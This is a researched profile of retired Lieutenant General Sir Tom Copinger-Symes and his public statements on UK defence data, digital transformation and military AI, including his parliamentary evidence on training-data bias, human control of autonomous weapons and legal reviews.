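# Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes on AI, data and the UK armed forces

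## His career, his posts and the public record

Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes (born 1969) is a retired British Army officer who spent his last six years in post on the digital side of UK defence. From 2019 he led the Ministry of Defence's digital transformation. From May 2022 to November 2025 he was deputy commander of Strategic Command, which ran capabilities shared by the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force, such as digital systems, intelligence and cyber operations. He spoke publicly about data and artificial intelligence (AI) in both posts. He gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons in September 2023 and to a House of Commons sub-committee on AI expertise in defence in March 2024. He held senior jobs in the organisations that were building and adopting military AI, but was never in charge of it.

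### From the infantry to data

Copinger-Symes joined the Royal Green Jackets, an infantry regiment, in 1992. He served in Northern Ireland, Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq, and commanded the 5th Battalion of The Rifles in Afghanistan from November 2011 to April 2012. From April 2014 he commanded the 1st Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Brigade, which gathers information on what an enemy is doing. In December 2017 he took over Force Troops Command, a division-level formation that later became 6th (UK) Division. He became Director of Military Digitisation in 2019.

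His authority on AI rests mainly on that last post. According to his official biography on the government's website, *Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes KCB CBE*, he was responsible there for the Digital Strategy for Defence. He was also responsible for creating the digital backbone (the networks, cloud services and data standards meant to connect all parts of defence), a software organisation called the Digital Foundry, and the Defence AI Centre, which supports AI work across the armed forces. He is a commander by career, not an engineer, and has been open about that. When he told the Lords that generative AI could now produce training images for military recognition systems, he added that he had not done it himself and was taking a bit of a risk in saying so.

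He was promoted to lieutenant general when he became deputy commander in May 2022. In August 2023 he also became Director General Joint Force Development, a post that covers military concepts, doctrine and training. He was knighted in the 2025 New Year Honours, so the parliamentary transcripts, which are earlier, do not use "Sir". He left the command in November 2025 and the Army in May 2026.

Since then he has been listed with a speakers' agency, JLA. Its profile, *Tom Copinger-Symes*, advertises talks on AI, cybersecurity and leadership, and mentions a particular interest in the resilience of the digital and AI supply chain. The profile is marketing copy, so its claims may be overstated. Its claim that he "founded" the Defence AI Centre is stronger than the official wording, and defence scientists, the procurement agency and the ministry's digital organisation run the centre jointly. As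 of December 2026, the profile is the only public evidence of work on AI, data or defence since he left the command. There is no known new appointment, paper or dated speech on those subjects.

### Strategic Command and its share of defence AI

The command began work in April 2012 as Joint Forces Command, after a review led by Lord Levene recommended putting capabilities that all three services need under one command. The ministry renamed it Strategic Command in December 2019 and Cyber and Specialist Operations Command in September 2025. It contained Defence Intelligence, the special forces, the medical services, the headquarters that runs overseas operations, and Defence Digital, which supplies the ministry's information technology. Defence Digital had a budget of more than £2 billion a year and about 2,400 staff when the ministry set it up in 2019.

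Introducing himself to the Lords' AI in Weapons Systems Committee, Copinger-Symes said that Strategic Command contained "many, not all" of the key elements of defence AI, according to the session's transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). The command included Defence Digital, a partner in the Defence AI Centre, and the Integration Design Authority, which he led and whose task was to make the separate services' systems work together. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary and one of its most senior civil servants, told the same committee that a new head of profession for AI skills would also be part of the command.

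A good deal of the responsibility for military AI lay outside Strategic Command. Head office was responsible for AI policy, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory did much of the research, and the services ran their own projects, including work at the Royal Air Force's Rapid Capabilities Office. Strategic Command itself had no single AI plan. When MPs asked in 2024 whether more commands would publish AI strategies, Copinger-Symes replied that his own would probably produce separate approaches for intelligence, digital, logistics and medicine.

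### Who answered for AI

The Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), the transcript of the Commons hearing, has the clearest account of who was responsible for AI in the ministry. The chair, Emma Lewell-Buck, asked who was in charge because, she said, her inquiry had struggled to find clear leadership among the ministry's many AI bodies. James Cartlidge, then Minister for Defence Procurement, replied that the Secretary of State was ultimately responsible and Lincoln was responsible day to day. Lincoln gave most of the remaining details.

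| Post or body | Role in AI, March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State for Defence | Ultimately responsible for the whole department |
| Second Permanent Secretary (Paul Lincoln) | Responsible day to day; chaired the AI delivery group |
| Defence AI and Autonomy Unit | Policy unit in head office, reporting to Lincoln; championed AI and kept the department's efforts coherent |
| Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for military capability (Lieutenant General Rob Magowan) | Oversaw the organisations that deliver military capability |
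| Chief information officer | Kept digital systems coherent across defence |
| Defence AI Centre | Supported AI projects; in contact with about 500 companies |
| The services and Strategic Command | Each delivered AI for its own requirements |

Neither man named the deputy commander of Strategic Command in that answer. John Spellar, a Labour MP, then pointed out that AI could only be a small part of Lincoln's job, and asked who was driving the work through. Lincoln described a "hub and spoke" arrangement in which the centre sets policy and standards and each command delivers. He did not name an official whose main job was to push AI adoption across the department. Accountability was therefore formally clear, but the push for adoption had to come from many places. When Copinger-Symes spoke about the digital foundations of AI, he was describing things he had helped to build. Lincoln was closer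 to the decisions on policy and ethics, and chaired the ministry's AI ethics panel.

These arrangements are changing. In June 2026, the month after Copinger-Symes retired, the Defence Secretary, John Healey, wrote to everyone in defence about AI, jointly with the Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director, the Permanent Secretary and the Chief of Defence Nuclear. Their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to bring AI into intelligence analysis, operational planning, the fight for the electromagnetic spectrum and swarms of uncrewed vehicles. They promised a new strategic approach to AI, with detailed plans from each area of defence, and listed a legal and ethical framework among the work still to do. Copinger-Symes's statements about structures and policy therefore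 apply to the period of the 2022 strategy.

### The policy and legal terms

That strategy, the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, is the ministry's plan for adopting AI. It lists actions under four strategic objectives, and the front-line commands had to draw up their own plans in response. The ministry published ethical principles for AI alongside it. In them, the ministry undertakes to reduce bias throughout a system's life. The fifth principle, which Lincoln read to the Lords, is that a system must be reliable, meaning that it does what its designers intended and performs within acceptable limits. The principles are departmental policy and apply in addition to the law.

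The law in question is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Lincoln named its four principles for the committee:

- Distinction: attackers must tell military targets from civilians.
- Proportionality: the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive for the military gain.
- Necessity: force must serve a legitimate military purpose.
- Humanity: weapons and tactics must not cause unnecessary suffering.

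Cartlidge argued for relying on this body of law on the grounds that it governs conduct in war, whatever the weapon, and that states already understand and accept it.

An Article 36 review checks whether a new weapon would be lawful to use under that law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to carry one out. Lincoln said that no weapon could enter UK service without a review, and that a system which taught itself to do something substantially different would need another. Outsiders have little means of checking the results. When Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Defence Secretary, asked when the ministry would resume publishing them, Cartlidge answered that publication was subject to national security. Legal teams at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham carry out the reviews. A month before the hearing, Copinger-Symes had taken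 on a brief that included doctrine, so the reviews were closely related to his responsibilities.

The terms for autonomy are harder, and much of the disagreement about UK policy depends on what they mean. Cartlidge read the Lords the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. He said there is no internationally agreed definition, and the UK government prefers to talk about "fully autonomous" weapons, which it says it does not have and does not intend to have. By that term he meant weapons with no appropriate human involvement at any stage. Lincoln said no human would be accountable for what a fully autonomous weapon did.

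Phalanx, a gun that protects Royal Navy ships, appears to meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon, because once the crew switch it on, it can fire at incoming munitions by itself within limits that people have programmed beforehand. Cartlidge says it has "elements of autonomy" but is not fully autonomous, because people designed its limits and a commanding officer decides when to turn it on. The government's assurance about fully autonomous weapons therefore does not rule out weapons that choose their own targets after activation.

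The government requires what it calls "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to the rules for using it and the decision to switch it on. How much involvement is enough, and at which stage, depends on the circumstances, so the requirement does not guarantee that a person will approve each shot. When Sarah Atherton, a Conservative MP, asked in 2024 for the ministry's definition of "meaningful human control", Cartlidge referred to "context-appropriate human involvement" instead.

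### What the record consists of

The two hearings are the best evidence of what Copinger-Symes said, because there are full transcripts and the questioners could press him. The Lords session of 7 September 2023 was the thirteenth of an inquiry that heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave written evidence itself. The committee could therefore compare the ministry's answers with many outside views. Its members also included people who knew the department, among them two former defence ministers and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a retired general. Their questions drew admissions that are rare in speeches. Browne, for example, got Copinger-Symes to agree that nobody can remove bias from training data completely.

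The hearings are much weaker evidence of his private opinions. He was a serving officer speaking for his department, with a minister beside him. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords committee, invited him and Lincoln to join in "under the guidance of the Minister", and Cartlidge answered most questions first, then passed the detail to one of them. Copinger-Symes did not necessarily agree with a colleague's answer just because he did not contradict it. Some answers were also incomplete on the day. The three witnesses offered several times to write to the committee, and Cartlidge sent the follow-up letter of 16 November 2023 that appears in the official list of publications, UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). The wording of the Lords transcript also calls for caution, because although it is headed "corrected", according to its notice to users neither members nor witnesses have had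 the opportunity to correct the record.

In speeches and podcasts he had more freedom to choose his subject and his words. But his hosts had usually invited him to explain the ministry's plans rather than test them, so a claim of progress in a talk needs support from another source. Some of the talks are available only as summaries, and others as little more than a title. SSPD's *Defence Keynote Speaker*, a page for a conference on signal processing in defence, gives the title "Information challenges in multi-domain integration" and a biography. DSEI Japan's *Tom Copinger-Symes* lists sessions in May 2025 on priority technologies for future warfare, and DSEI's *Tom Copinger-Symes KCB CBE*, from the London arms fair, lists two panels that September on recruiting and keeping skilled people. These listings are good evidence of which subjects he spoke on and when, but not of what he argued.

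SSPD and the technology trade association techUK, in *Lieutenant General T R Copinger-Symes CBE*, printed biographies for their events that share whole sentences with the government's own. Their agreement therefore adds no independent support for the government's account of his career. Copinger-Symes was responsible for the Digital Strategy for Defence, but the ministry issued it as departmental policy, so its statements are better evidence of the ministry's position than of his.

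## Data and digital transformation in his speeches and interviews

Between 2020 and 2023, Copinger-Symes argued repeatedly that the armed forces had to sort out their data, networks and skills before they could use AI on a large scale. In Defence Digital's *Spotlight on Military Digitisation* (2020), an early interview as Director of Military Digitisation, he called himself the "military conscience" of the civilians who ran defence IT, and the "digital conscience" of senior officers. He had started without staff or a desk, and by then had a team of seven. One of his aims was to "digitise the battlespace", which meant linking the technology on ships, aircraft and vehicles to headquarters, bases and supply chains, so that data could flow both ways.

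*Defence's Digital Disruptor* (James, 2020) reports that he was also asked to act as director of strategy, which probably explains how an infantryman came to be responsible for a digital strategy. Mivy James, who interviewed him twice, worked for BAE Systems, a large defence supplier that published both interviews. They are friendly, but they quote him at length.

### The strategy and its three parts

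The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Strategy for Defence* (2021) begins with a blunt list of problems. Data was stuck in silos, much of the technology was fragmented and obsolete, digital skills were short, and processes belonged to the industrial age. The ministry planned to invest an extra £1.6 billion over ten years and set out what it wanted by 2025:

- **The digital backbone** would connect sensors, decision-makers and "effectors" (weapons and other means of acting on a target) across all the services. Its main technical parts were cloud computing at every security classification, new networks and common services for users.
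- **The Digital Foundry** would bring together software and data teams from across defence, including the Defence AI Centre, to build tools on top of the backbone.
- **A skilled digital workforce** would follow one plan and one set of standards, while everyone else in defence learned to use data in their own jobs.

Copinger-Symes emphasised skills most. He told James (2021), in *Unleashing the power of data for the military*, that his order of importance was people, process, data and then technology. Mönch's *UK is Good at Digital…* reported that he gave his top three priorities as "people, people, people" at the DSEI arms fair in September 2021. In the same talk he said the Foundry's first task was to publish defence's technical standards online so that other parts of defence, and later companies, could see the requirements they had to meet.

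He also distinguished between digitisation, using digital tools to do existing tasks better, and digitalisation, rethinking how the forces operate and fight. He expected digitalisation to be hard. He told James that service personnel tended to think of a capability as a large piece of hardware built to requirements that might be 10 or 20 years old, although software was starting to matter more.

### Why AI depends on shared data

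The ministry's strategy illustrates the connection with the example of hunting for sea mines, which covers collecting, moving and reusing sonar data. The details below about labelling and standards are general features of machine learning.

1. **Collection.** Mine-hunting missions record large volumes of detailed sonar data. Under the ministry's data rules, someone must look after data for longer than the project that produced it.
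2. **Labelling.** A recognition system usually learns from examples, so people have to mark which sonar echoes are mines and which are rocks. Synthetic data can fill some of the gaps.
3. **Common standards.** If two ships record positions or types of object differently, analysts must convert the records before they can train one system on both.
4. **Shared networks.** The plan was to send the sonar data back to the UK over the backbone, at the Secret classification. Updated software has to travel the other way.
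5. **Reuse.** Analysts can then use the same data to spot changes on the seabed, and researchers can use it to develop new tools.

Copinger-Symes described the fourth step in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), the transcript of a November hearing on the strategy. An MP asked how the Navy could quickly update the software on an aircraft carrier. He replied that the backbone would bring back data on new threats and send new software forward, but ships would still need fallback modes for when the connection failed.

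One team can train a useful AI system on its own data without a backbone, but his argument was about scale. He told James that without shared services, good ideas would remain "pinpricks of excellence", and that the Defence AI Centre would depend on a much wider digital ecosystem to get its tools into general use. The Ministry of Defence's *Data Strategy for Defence* (2021) likewise says that the success of the Foundry and the AI centre depends on data.

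### Analysis, automation and autonomy

He gave his simplest account of what all this data is for on General Talk, a podcast by the Army Benevolent Fund, a soldiers' charity. He named three data-driven capabilities (analysis, automation and autonomy) that deliver "precision, speed and mass". Only a short, undated summary of the episode is available in writing. It lists him as deputy commander, without a knighthood, so the episode probably dates from between May 2022 and the end of 2024. The summary has no definitions or military examples, but he gave examples of analysis and automation elsewhere.

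Analysis means finding patterns in data so that people can make better decisions. At the 2022 hearing he described a programme called R2D2, which combined data on people and equipment to show how ready the forces were, without anyone having to request the information. He hoped it would eventually model the options in a crisis and the risks of each, but told the Public Accounts Committee twice that it could not do that yet.

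When Copinger-Symes joined the Army, a liaison officer would carry a piece of paper across a headquarters to pass information to an ally. He wanted to automate this so that data flowed without a human in between, because every millisecond saved was an advantage in battle.

Autonomy goes further, in that a system works out for itself how to do a task, within limits that people set. For example (the example is not his), a group of uncrewed boats could divide up a stretch of sea and search it for mines while one operator supervises them all. He had told James in 2021 that automation, robotics and autonomy would help a small country generate more mass from the people it had.

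The summary does not pair analysis, automation and autonomy with individual benefits. His other remarks mostly fit the natural pairing of analysis with precision, automation with speed and autonomy with mass, but in practice the benefits overlap. For example, better analysis also saves time.

### Cyber operations and the lessons of Ukraine

His best-documented interview as deputy commander is mainly about cyber operations. In The Record's *British Army general says UK now conducting ‘hunt forward’ operations* (2023), he gave the first explicit confirmation that British forces were conducting these operations, in which military specialists go to a host country and look for intruders on its networks. He mentioned AI only in passing, as one of the things speakers at DSEI wanted industry's help with.

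Copinger-Symes said that Ukraine, with help from companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, had moved its data out of Kyiv and into secure cloud-like storage. He compared this to Charles de Gaulle leaving Paris with the gold and state papers. He also pointed out that tanks and aircraft do not fight with a cable attached, so they depend on the radio spectrum, where an enemy can interfere. He thought neither side in a war between equals could expect to control the spectrum for long. This matters for the backbone because its links to the front line are the most exposed to attack. He cautioned that, as leaders of the cyber domain, he and his colleagues were more prone than most to draw the lessons they wanted from Ukraine.

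He told The Record that defence was running out of skills and people faster than money. A new bursary scheme in Lancashire would start with about 100 people and £1 million, and he hoped to expand it to thousands. David Williams, then the ministry's top civil servant, had told MPs in 2022 that access to skills was more likely than funding to limit delivery. *The Digital Strategy for Defence*, a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, also listed scarce digital skills among the ministry's continuing problems.

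His other appearances add little on AI. The written summary of an undated Defense & Aerospace Report podcast with him lists "getting the AI balance right in warfighting" among the topics but does not record what balance he favoured. Only the titles are available for his SSPD lecture on multi-domain integration and his 2025 sessions at DSEI Japan and in London. He had explained multi-domain integration to James as making the whole of defence greater than the sum of its parts, using data to connect them.

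### What the auditors and MPs found

The NAO reviewed the strategy in October 2022, five months after Copinger-Symes had left the digitisation post. It thought the strategy was consistent with good practice and had strong support from the ministry's leaders. But the ministry had no complete picture of its progress, so it could not readily show whether it was on track, and the NAO called the 2025 target "ambitious". Part of the difficulty was that Charlie Forte, the chief information officer leading the work, did not directly control all of the digital budget. The NAO's *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022) estimated that £1.7 billion of the annual £4.4 billion was outside his direct control.

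At the hearing that followed, Forte said that about 80% of the effort was still going into building foundations and 20% into using them. He wanted to reverse those proportions by 2025. Copinger-Symes, sitting beside him, was open about how much remained to be done. The MPs were not reassured, and in February 2023 the Public Accounts Committee's *Time for MoD to fundamentally change the way it operates, says PAC* stated that the ministry still had no adequate delivery plan and that two critical IT projects were now rated unachievable. Computer Weekly reported that the committee doubted the ministry could meet its 2025 aims with more than 90 digital projects, many old systems and a shortage of specialists.

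The ministry's later figures look much better. Defence Digital achieved 93% of its "significant customer milestones" in the financial year 2022–23, up from 78% in 2021–22 and 57% in 2020–21, according to Lincoln's *Letter to Meg Hillier MP, Chair of the Public Accounts Committee* (2023). The ministry's goal had been 90%, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

But in January 2025 Emma Lewell-Buck, presenting the Defence Sub-Committee's findings to the Commons, said the backbone was behind schedule. She added that the ministry had to get better at collecting, labelling and sharing data, the first steps in training any military AI system.

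Both statements can be true because they measure different things. Lincoln's percentage covers one organisation's milestones in one year, while the backbone is a multi-year programme that depends on every part of defence. Lincoln also introduced the figure with the words "Beyond the GMPP", the government's list of its largest projects, which suggests the count excluded those projects, although the wording is ambiguous. Their ratings in the same letter were much less impressive, with five major digital programmes at amber and one at red. The red one, MODNET Evolve, included future systems for Secret information, and that part was being reset. Preparations to buy the new communications network, rated amber, had only just begun.

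Minor and vital milestones also count equally in a percentage, and a project may reset its dates and then meet the new ones. Lincoln's figure is good evidence that Defence Digital became better at finishing planned work, but weak evidence of progress on the backbone. A more direct measure in his letter was the number of applications using the new digital identity service, which was 15 in August 2023 against a target of 50 by 2025.

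### The backbone and the targeting web in 2026

The ministry did not complete the backbone by 2025. In Defence Digital's *Building on the progress of the past year and moving forward* (2026), published in February, officials reported that a website with standards and designs for teams and partners was live. This is close to the service Copinger-Symes had promised at DSEI in 2021. But the officials were still working on a clearer "north star" for the backbone, which they said would develop as funding and business cases became clearer. In *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over ‘exceptionally vulnerable’ networks*, Rozouvan (2025) reported that Brigadier Jamie Balfour, the head of digital strategy, had called the forces' data and network "exceptionally vulnerable". At the time, the ministry expected to publish a new digital and data strategy before the third quarter of 2026.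 Forte retired in June 2026.

The main military project that relies on the backbone is the digital targeting web, a set of linked systems for finding targets and choosing how to attack them. In a hypothetical example from Parliament's science and technology office (POST, 2026), a ground radar picks up a possible enemy tank, and the system alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon within reach. The web is meant to support human decisions, not replace them. It is narrower than what was promised for 2025 in the 2021 strategy, under which the backbone would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all of defence. POST warned that delays to the backbone could delay the web.

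The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a first version of the digital targeting web in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. In December 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard said in an answer, *Military Intelligence* (2025), that the Ministry of Defence was still defining what the first version would contain and had no target date for full implementation. He added in a separate answer that the ministry had signed no contracts since June to deliver the web's equipment or capabilities. In January 2026 he said that the first version would digitise selected targeting processes, and that plans for a wider web by 2027 were going ahead. In March the ministry published its first list of problems for industry to solve, the *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026).

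Soldiers used the digital targeting web in a May 2026 exercise as part of the Army's Asgard project, and on 30 June the government allocated the web another £1.8 billion, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK DIP 2026*. The government had announced £1 billion for it in 2025. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the ministry has delivered the first version.

The success of the digital targeting web will be difficult to judge. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, criticises the lack of measurable objectives. Officials had told companies that they wanted to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030, but had not said by how much. Copinger-Symes named almost the same three benefits in the General Talk podcast.

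## Human control and trust: evidence to the House of Lords

Copinger-Symes argued to the Lords committee on AI in weapons on 7 September 2023 that the armed forces already know how to make dangerous equipment safe and train people to use it lawfully, and that AI meant adapting those habits. He was persuasive on training data and on soldiers' trust in their equipment, but less sure about weapons that keep learning in service. The committee put its hardest questions about human control to the minister, James Cartlidge, and the senior official, Paul Lincoln. Question numbers below refer to the Lords hearing unless marked "Commons".

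The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. In a summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), the committee agreed with the Ministry of Defence's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that the reality fell short. The government answered each recommendation in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024).

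### Training data and bias

Lord Mitchell asked how the ministry obtained unbiased, representative training data (Q170). Copinger-Symes replied that anyone training a system to recognise cats can use the whole internet, but for an enemy tank the forces can use only the images they hold, mostly from places where they have operated or gathered intelligence. If most of those show the tank against a dark green European background, he said, the system may miss it in a desert, a jungle or the Arctic.

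Testers could easily overlook this. Suppose, for illustration, that the ministry has 100 images of the tank, 90 of them from Europe, and the trained system finds 95% of tanks in European scenes but only 40% elsewhere. On a test set with the same mix, it would find a respectable 89.5% of the tanks, even though it would miss six out of ten in a desert.

His remedy was to add synthetic images of the tank in other surroundings. This is how that might even out the invented set:

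| Background (illustration only) | Real images | Synthetic images added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European countryside | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Desert | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Jungle | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Arctic | 1 | 89 | 90 |

He said that three years earlier people would have had to assemble such a set by hand. Generative AI could now show the same tank in many landscapes and under many kinds of camouflage, which would also make the system harder to fool (Q171). In March 2024, according to the Defence Sub-Committee, he told MPs that synthetic data also need not be secret, so companies could train models on it outside the ministry's secure systems and bring the models in later (Commons Q131). Lincoln added that images of civilian vehicles would help a system tell them from military ones.

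Lord Browne of Ladyton objected that synthetic data would not eliminate bias, because its makers have biases too and a generative model may have learned from biased data (Q174). Copinger-Symes agreed that nobody could eliminate bias completely, and said the ministry could control only for the biases it knew about. In the table, 84 of the 90 desert images are synthetic, so if the generator draws desert light or dust wrongly, the error will affect nearly everything the system learns about deserts. The obvious check is to test the system on real images from the place where the forces will use it, but those images are scarce.

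He also wanted to keep this kind of bias separate from the kind people discuss in civilian life. That is reasonable for the backgrounds in tank images, but bias can also come from human choices that more varied backgrounds would not correct. Taniel Yusef, a researcher and campaigner, had told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that people also choose the labels and set the threshold at which a system treats something as a target. A small change in that threshold could make the system miss an enemy or fail to recognise a child it should protect.

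The committee recommended continuous audits of datasets and, where appropriate, independent certification. It was also concerned that the Ministry of Defence might be unable to inspect the data behind tools it bought. The ministry promised to look at making suppliers more open about their models and how they had trained them, but did not commit to independent certification.

### Trust in the equipment

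Lord Triesman asked which AI systems the ministry used for targeting, and whether it compared them with human-operated ones (Q172). Copinger-Symes said that several systems, particularly for recognition tasks, were mostly still in research and development. He gave the recent evacuation of civilians from Sudan as an example of AI in use. The forces had worked with industry to use commercial tools to look for safe places to move people to, and for gatherings of civilians, rather than for the enemy.

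Copinger-Symes said the ministry would want to know whether a system was better value than ten analysts looking at the same imagery, but he gave no results from such a comparison. The committee later recommended benchmarking autonomous weapons against human-operated systems, including the mistakes humans make. The ministry replied that its priority was how well people and machines performed together, so it would also consider the effect on operators' workload.

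Copinger-Symes made his best argument about trust when Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked what the ministry would do if an AI system went wrong in a simulator and killed its operator (Q173). Newspapers had reported such an incident in an American trial, though the Americans denied it. Copinger-Symes said that accidents happened with conventional weapons too, though rarely, and that the forces would hold an inquiry and stop using all similar systems until they had found the cause. Otherwise soldiers, sailors and aviators would not trust the equipment or use it, so on this view safety is a condition of adopting AI.

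People can also trust a machine too much, which he did not discuss. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who gave evidence in the same session as Yusef, said she had recently put a bug into her own code because she accepted a bad suggestion from ChatGPT. Researchers call this automation bias, and she said nobody knew how to eliminate it. She also retold a story from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a navy pilot on a training exercise who selected a dummy missile. The aircraft's automatic system had no way to detect that this was an exercise. When it detected an obstruction in the firing tube, it switched to another tube and fired a live missile.

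Training is the usual defence against both problems. The committee wanted operators to understand a system's limits well enough to override it. The ministry agreed and said it was exploring a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular re-certification where appropriate.

Lord Grocott raised another strain on operators, that of killing from thousands of miles away (Q180). Copinger-Symes said this was a matter of distance and had nothing to do with autonomy as such. The Army had traditionally provided chaplains for troops who deployed overseas, but people in Britain now also took part in the fighting, including through cyber operations, and then went home to their families at night. He wanted to extend pastoral care, comradeship and leadership to them. When Grocott asked what the UK had learned from its allies, Copinger-Symes said they shared lessons, but he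 could not point to a specific one.

### Weapons that go on learning

Lincoln had said that although AI was a novel technology, the ministry's approach to it was not. Lord Clement-Jones asked how that fitted with the ministry's emphasis on special ethical principles for AI (Q175). Cartlidge conceded that AI raised issues of its own, particularly in weapons, and Lincoln explained that the principles came on top of the usual safety cases, trials and legal reviews. Copinger-Symes said that he did not want to sound complacent and that defence had to keep checking whether its processes were good enough (Q176).

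They may not be good enough for a weapon that changes after it enters service, which the Bishop of Coventry asked about. An Article 36 review has usually taken place before deployment. That works for a shell, because the shells gunners fire behave like the ones the lawyers assessed. But suppose lawyers approve a drone that attacks armoured vehicles and adjusts its own recognition model after every mission. After fifty missions, it may be treating some lorries as armoured vehicles. The lawyers never approved a drone that does this, and nobody decided to change it.

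Copinger-Symes agreed with Lincoln that such a weapon would need a new review. He added that the ministry was looking at "in-field assessments", which would check a learning system where the forces were using it instead of sending it back. He admitted that defence was "probably not there yet".

Such checks would have to be quick, because if a system changes every week and its review takes months, the lawyers will always be assessing an old version. The bishop asked how long a review took, and none of the witnesses could give a typical figure. Cartlidge later passed on a note from officials that an urgent case could be very quick and a complex weapon could take far longer (Q179). Someone also has to notice when a system has changed, so the committee asked the ministry to set thresholds that would trigger a new review. The ministry answered that a new review would be appropriate after "material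 changes" and accepted that its process would have to adapt, but set no threshold.

Browne asked Lincoln whether a "black box", a system that even its builders cannot explain, could pass a review (Q179). Lincoln replied that people needed to understand how a weapon operated, and that it had to take safe, repeatable steps and be demonstrably reliable. This left the question open, because a black box would fail if understanding means being able to explain the system's internal workings, but might pass if it means knowing from tests what the system will do. However, the committee thought it might be impossible to test an autonomous weapon against every situation it could meet.

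Lincoln also told the committee that the ministry was writing rules to put its ethical principles into practice, and that developers would have to analyse the hazards of using AI (Q187). The rules became the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024). According to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the directive covers governance, safety, security and assurance, and its five principles include understanding and reliability. So the ministry now has rules specific to AI, which supports Clement-Jones's point more than Lincoln's first answer.

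The directive also goes some way towards the checks Copinger-Symes had in mind. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system can pass its tests and still fail six months into operational use because its input data has changed or the enemy has adapted, even if the system has learned nothing new. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which leaves a lot to judgement. The second part of the rules, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not available to the general public, according to Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*, so outsiders could not readily check how project teams made those judgements.

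### How close a human has to be

Cartlidge's main example of human control was the Phalanx gun, which he said was lawful because people set its limits and decide when to switch it on (Q176). He reasoned similarly about anti-tank mines (Q177). Nobody controls a mine when it goes off, but people designed it for a specific purpose.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron tested the argument on a harder case (Q189). He asked whether, if 100,000 small drones attacked Britain and a person released a defensive swarm whose drones decided for themselves how to engage them, the order to release the swarm would be enough human involvement. Cartlidge called this hypothetical, but said that a swarm with tightly drawn limits would "arguably" be compatible as long as it was not fully autonomous. Fairfax replied that in his example the drones were fully autonomous once released. Lincoln returned to the limits set at the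 design stage, and pointed to the Patriot missiles defending Ukraine, which have to work faster than a human could. Neither Cartlidge nor Lincoln gave a plain yes or no, and Copinger-Symes did not comment.

Their reasoning seems to imply that if a switch and programmed limits are enough for a gun, they should be enough for a swarm. The argument is weaker for a swarm, though, because Phalanx protects the ship it is mounted on, while drones may spread over a wide area with people below, so a single order to release them covers many more decisions.

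Both examples also fall outside the main dispute, because the target is a machine. Nolan, who has worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the committee that the campaign was not asking anyone to give up missile defences (Q158). It wanted a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, and its main concern was whether they should be able to target people.

Copinger-Symes came closest to addressing this in March 2024, when Richard Drax MP asked whether any equipment would not benefit from AI. He said it was a principled view that, in decisions to kill people, "you want to have human involvement quite close to that decision" (Commons Q113). That appears to be a stricter standard than the official phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", because an engineer who set a weapon's limits years earlier is not close to the decision. But he did not say how close humans should be, or whether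 he meant close in time, place or the chain of command. He was giving a spoken answer to a question about procurement, so his words are better evidence of his instincts than of any rule.

In the Lords debate on the report in April 2024, Earl Attlee showed why such a rule is attractive and why it might not last (House of Lords, 2024). He imagined a drone finding enemy armoured vehicles parked close together in the open, with their crews sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer who had read that enemy units were losing cohesion would see that this one had given up, but a drone might not. Attlee also pointed out that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. He argued that a country fighting for survival would then have to let its drones choose targets themselves or risk losing the war.

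The ministry said in its response that fast air defence or a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. Yusef objected that the term "context-appropriate" did not settle who decides what is appropriate in which context, or how anyone would verify it. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations who gave evidence beside her, was more hopeful. He thought the idea might gain acceptance, but that its meaning had yet to be spelled out.

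Copinger-Symes singled out only nuclear weapons for special caution. He told Drax that defence would have to be "very thoughtful" about using AI there, for ethical and practical reasons. Lincoln then said that the UK was not using AI in nuclear weapons systems (Commons Q114). The Lords committee had wanted the government to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. The government promised only that humans would keep political control of the weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording leaves open whether AI will be used in those systems in future, which Lincoln's statement did not address.

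### Winning within the law

Lord Houghton of Richmond, a retired general, worried that tight rules would deny British forces the advantages of AI while their opponents ignored such rules (Q182). Cartlidge answered that the UK must not hold itself back unnecessarily but had to stay within international law. Lincoln said the law already balanced military necessity against humanity.

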